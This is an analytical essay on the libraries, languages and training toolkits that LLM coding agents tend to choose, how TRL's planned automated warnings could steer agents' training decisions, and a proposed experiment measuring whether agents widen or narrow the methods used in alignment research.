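*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of which libraries models choose. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, 525 Python tasks without naming a library, and asked for three answers to each. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, though other wordings gave similar results.

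Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, which was normal for this set of tasks, since the reference solutions used 34. Twist and colleagues nevertheless consider this a lack of diversity. The stronger evidence comes from open-ended projects, for which each model wrote the first code 100 times. Asked to start a deep learning project, seven of the eight models used TensorFlow or its companion Keras more often than PyTorch. Researchers had overwhelmingly moved to PyTorch by 2022, so these models' choices reflected older practice.

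The models also chose languages that suited the task poorly. Twist and colleagues described five high-performance projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, for which Python is usually too slow. The models still used Python 58 percent of the time and never used Rust. The languages and libraries that models recommended also often differed from the ones they used, so asking a model for advice did not reliably show what it would do.

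Coding agents working inside existing projects rarely add new libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes by five agents and found that only 1.3 percent added a new library. The changes used 3,988 different external libraries, which Twist and Zhang take as a sign that agents choose more widely when they have a whole project to read. But the changes came from 1,832 projects that already used many different libraries, so the variety may come from the projects. An agent in a laboratory that already uses TRL will probably keep using TRL.

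Newer agents seem more willing to do without a library. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as adding switches that turn features on and off. Writing custom code instead of installing a product was the most common single choice overall, and it appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. The count favours custom code because it can appear in any category, while each product belongs to only one. In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up by the same company, Amplifying, models trained on data up to August 2025 built their own solution in 11 to 14 percent of answers, and two models with data up to January 2026 did so in about 21 percent. These requests concerned ordinary software, not research, and custom code is not necessarily varied, since many copies of one model may all write much the same thing.

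None of these studies asked an agent to choose an alignment toolkit. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* shows one way a plugin could make that choice for the agent. It describes a plugin with 34,575 installs that lets Claude Code train models through TRL, and it lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and reward modelling. An agent with this plugin can still write code for PPO or debate training, but the list it starts with includes neither.

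### TRL's planned advice to agents

In March 2026, Hugging Face announced a plan to make TRL's training runs easier for agents to interpret. TRL already records numbers such as the loss, and people guess from the curves whether the run is going well. Under the plan, TRL would detect problems itself and print warnings in a fixed format, each with a suggested remedy. The remedy in each of Hugging Face's three examples could be wrong for some experiments.

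| What TRL would detect | Suggested remedy | When the remedy could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The run uses only 34% of the GPU's memory | Raise the batch size from 4 to 16 | The run is one side of a comparison |
| Rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.01 | Revisit the reward function | The prompts are too easy or too hard |
| The ratio $\rho$ is outside 0.8 to 1.2 in 43% of updates | Lower the learning rate | The method deliberately allows larger changes |

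Increasing the batch size uses more memory and also reduces the number of updates. With 8,000 examples and one GPU, going from 4 to 16 cuts the updates from 2,000 to 500. DPO needs less memory than PPO, so an agent comparing them might get the warning only for DPO and enlarge only DPO's batches. The result would then partly reflect the difference in batch size.

The advice about rewards is riskier for alignment research. If a model gets every answer in a group right, the rewards are identical and the remedy is a harder prompt. An agent that rewrites the reward function instead changes what the model is trained to do. The diagnosis in Hugging Face's example, that the advantages have collapsed, may also be wrong. Rewards of 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 have a standard deviation of only 0.01, but GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by that standard deviation, so the advantages are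 still 1 and −1.

Warnings like these would help beginners and catch many real mistakes. A group whose first PPO run fails because of a bad setting might correct the setting instead of giving up on PPO. But a threshold that suits popular methods could make an unusual method look broken, and an agent working overnight might abandon it before a person sees the results. TRL's developers would in effect decide what a healthy run looks like for everyone whose agents follow the advice, possibly including users of tools built on TRL. Researchers could limit the damage by publishing the warnings their agents received and the changes made in response.

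Some evidence counts against giving agents too much procedure. Wen and colleagues found in early tests that human-designed workflows often made their agents perform worse. However, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists AutoTrainess, which gives agents explicit workflows and constraints, among the systems that improved results on PostTrainBench.

### Testing whether agents widen or narrow research

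If coding agents matter mostly because they make code easier to write, researchers should study more methods that have no trainer in a toolkit, and adding a method to a toolkit should have less effect on how many people use that method. If agents' shared habits matter most, separate teams should keep arriving at the same few methods whichever toolkit they have. Testing these predictions requires measuring the variety of ideas across teams that can't see one another's work, rather than counting the ideas in one team's run, because every team might explore the same ten ideas.

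Agents make this easy to test, because an experimenter can give hundreds of them the same problem and assign their tools at random. Half could have TRL installed and half verl, with permission to write anything else they want. The entropy of the methods they propose then splits into two parts:

$$H(M)=H(M\mid T)+I(M;T)$$

Here $M$ is the method and $T$ is the toolkit. $H(M\mid T)$ is the average entropy among agents with the same toolkit, and $I(M;T)$ is the part of the total entropy that differences between toolkits explain. The table shows three possible results.

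| Main influence | Agents with TRL | Agents with verl | $H(M)$ | $I(M;T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | 80% DPO, 20% GRPO | 20% DPO, 80% GRPO | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Shared habits | 80% DPO, 20% GRPO | 80% DPO, 20% GRPO | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cheap code | eight methods equally | eight methods equally | 3.00 | 0 |

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a planned study, will test whether coding agents tend to choose the same libraries. It will check whether one library accounts for more than half of the choices, and whether the most-chosen library stays the same across two coding tools and two programming languages. The same test would work for agents' choices of training methods.

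Asking agents only for a proposal and its code would avoid most of the GPU costs. At Chen and colleagues' figure of about $4 per agent-hour, 300 one-hour runs would cost about $1,200. The experiment should include agents from several companies, since a habit of Claude's would matter less if other models had different habits. It would also need proposals from people working on the same problem, because the agents' proposals could be less varied than is ideal but still more varied than those of the researchers they assist.
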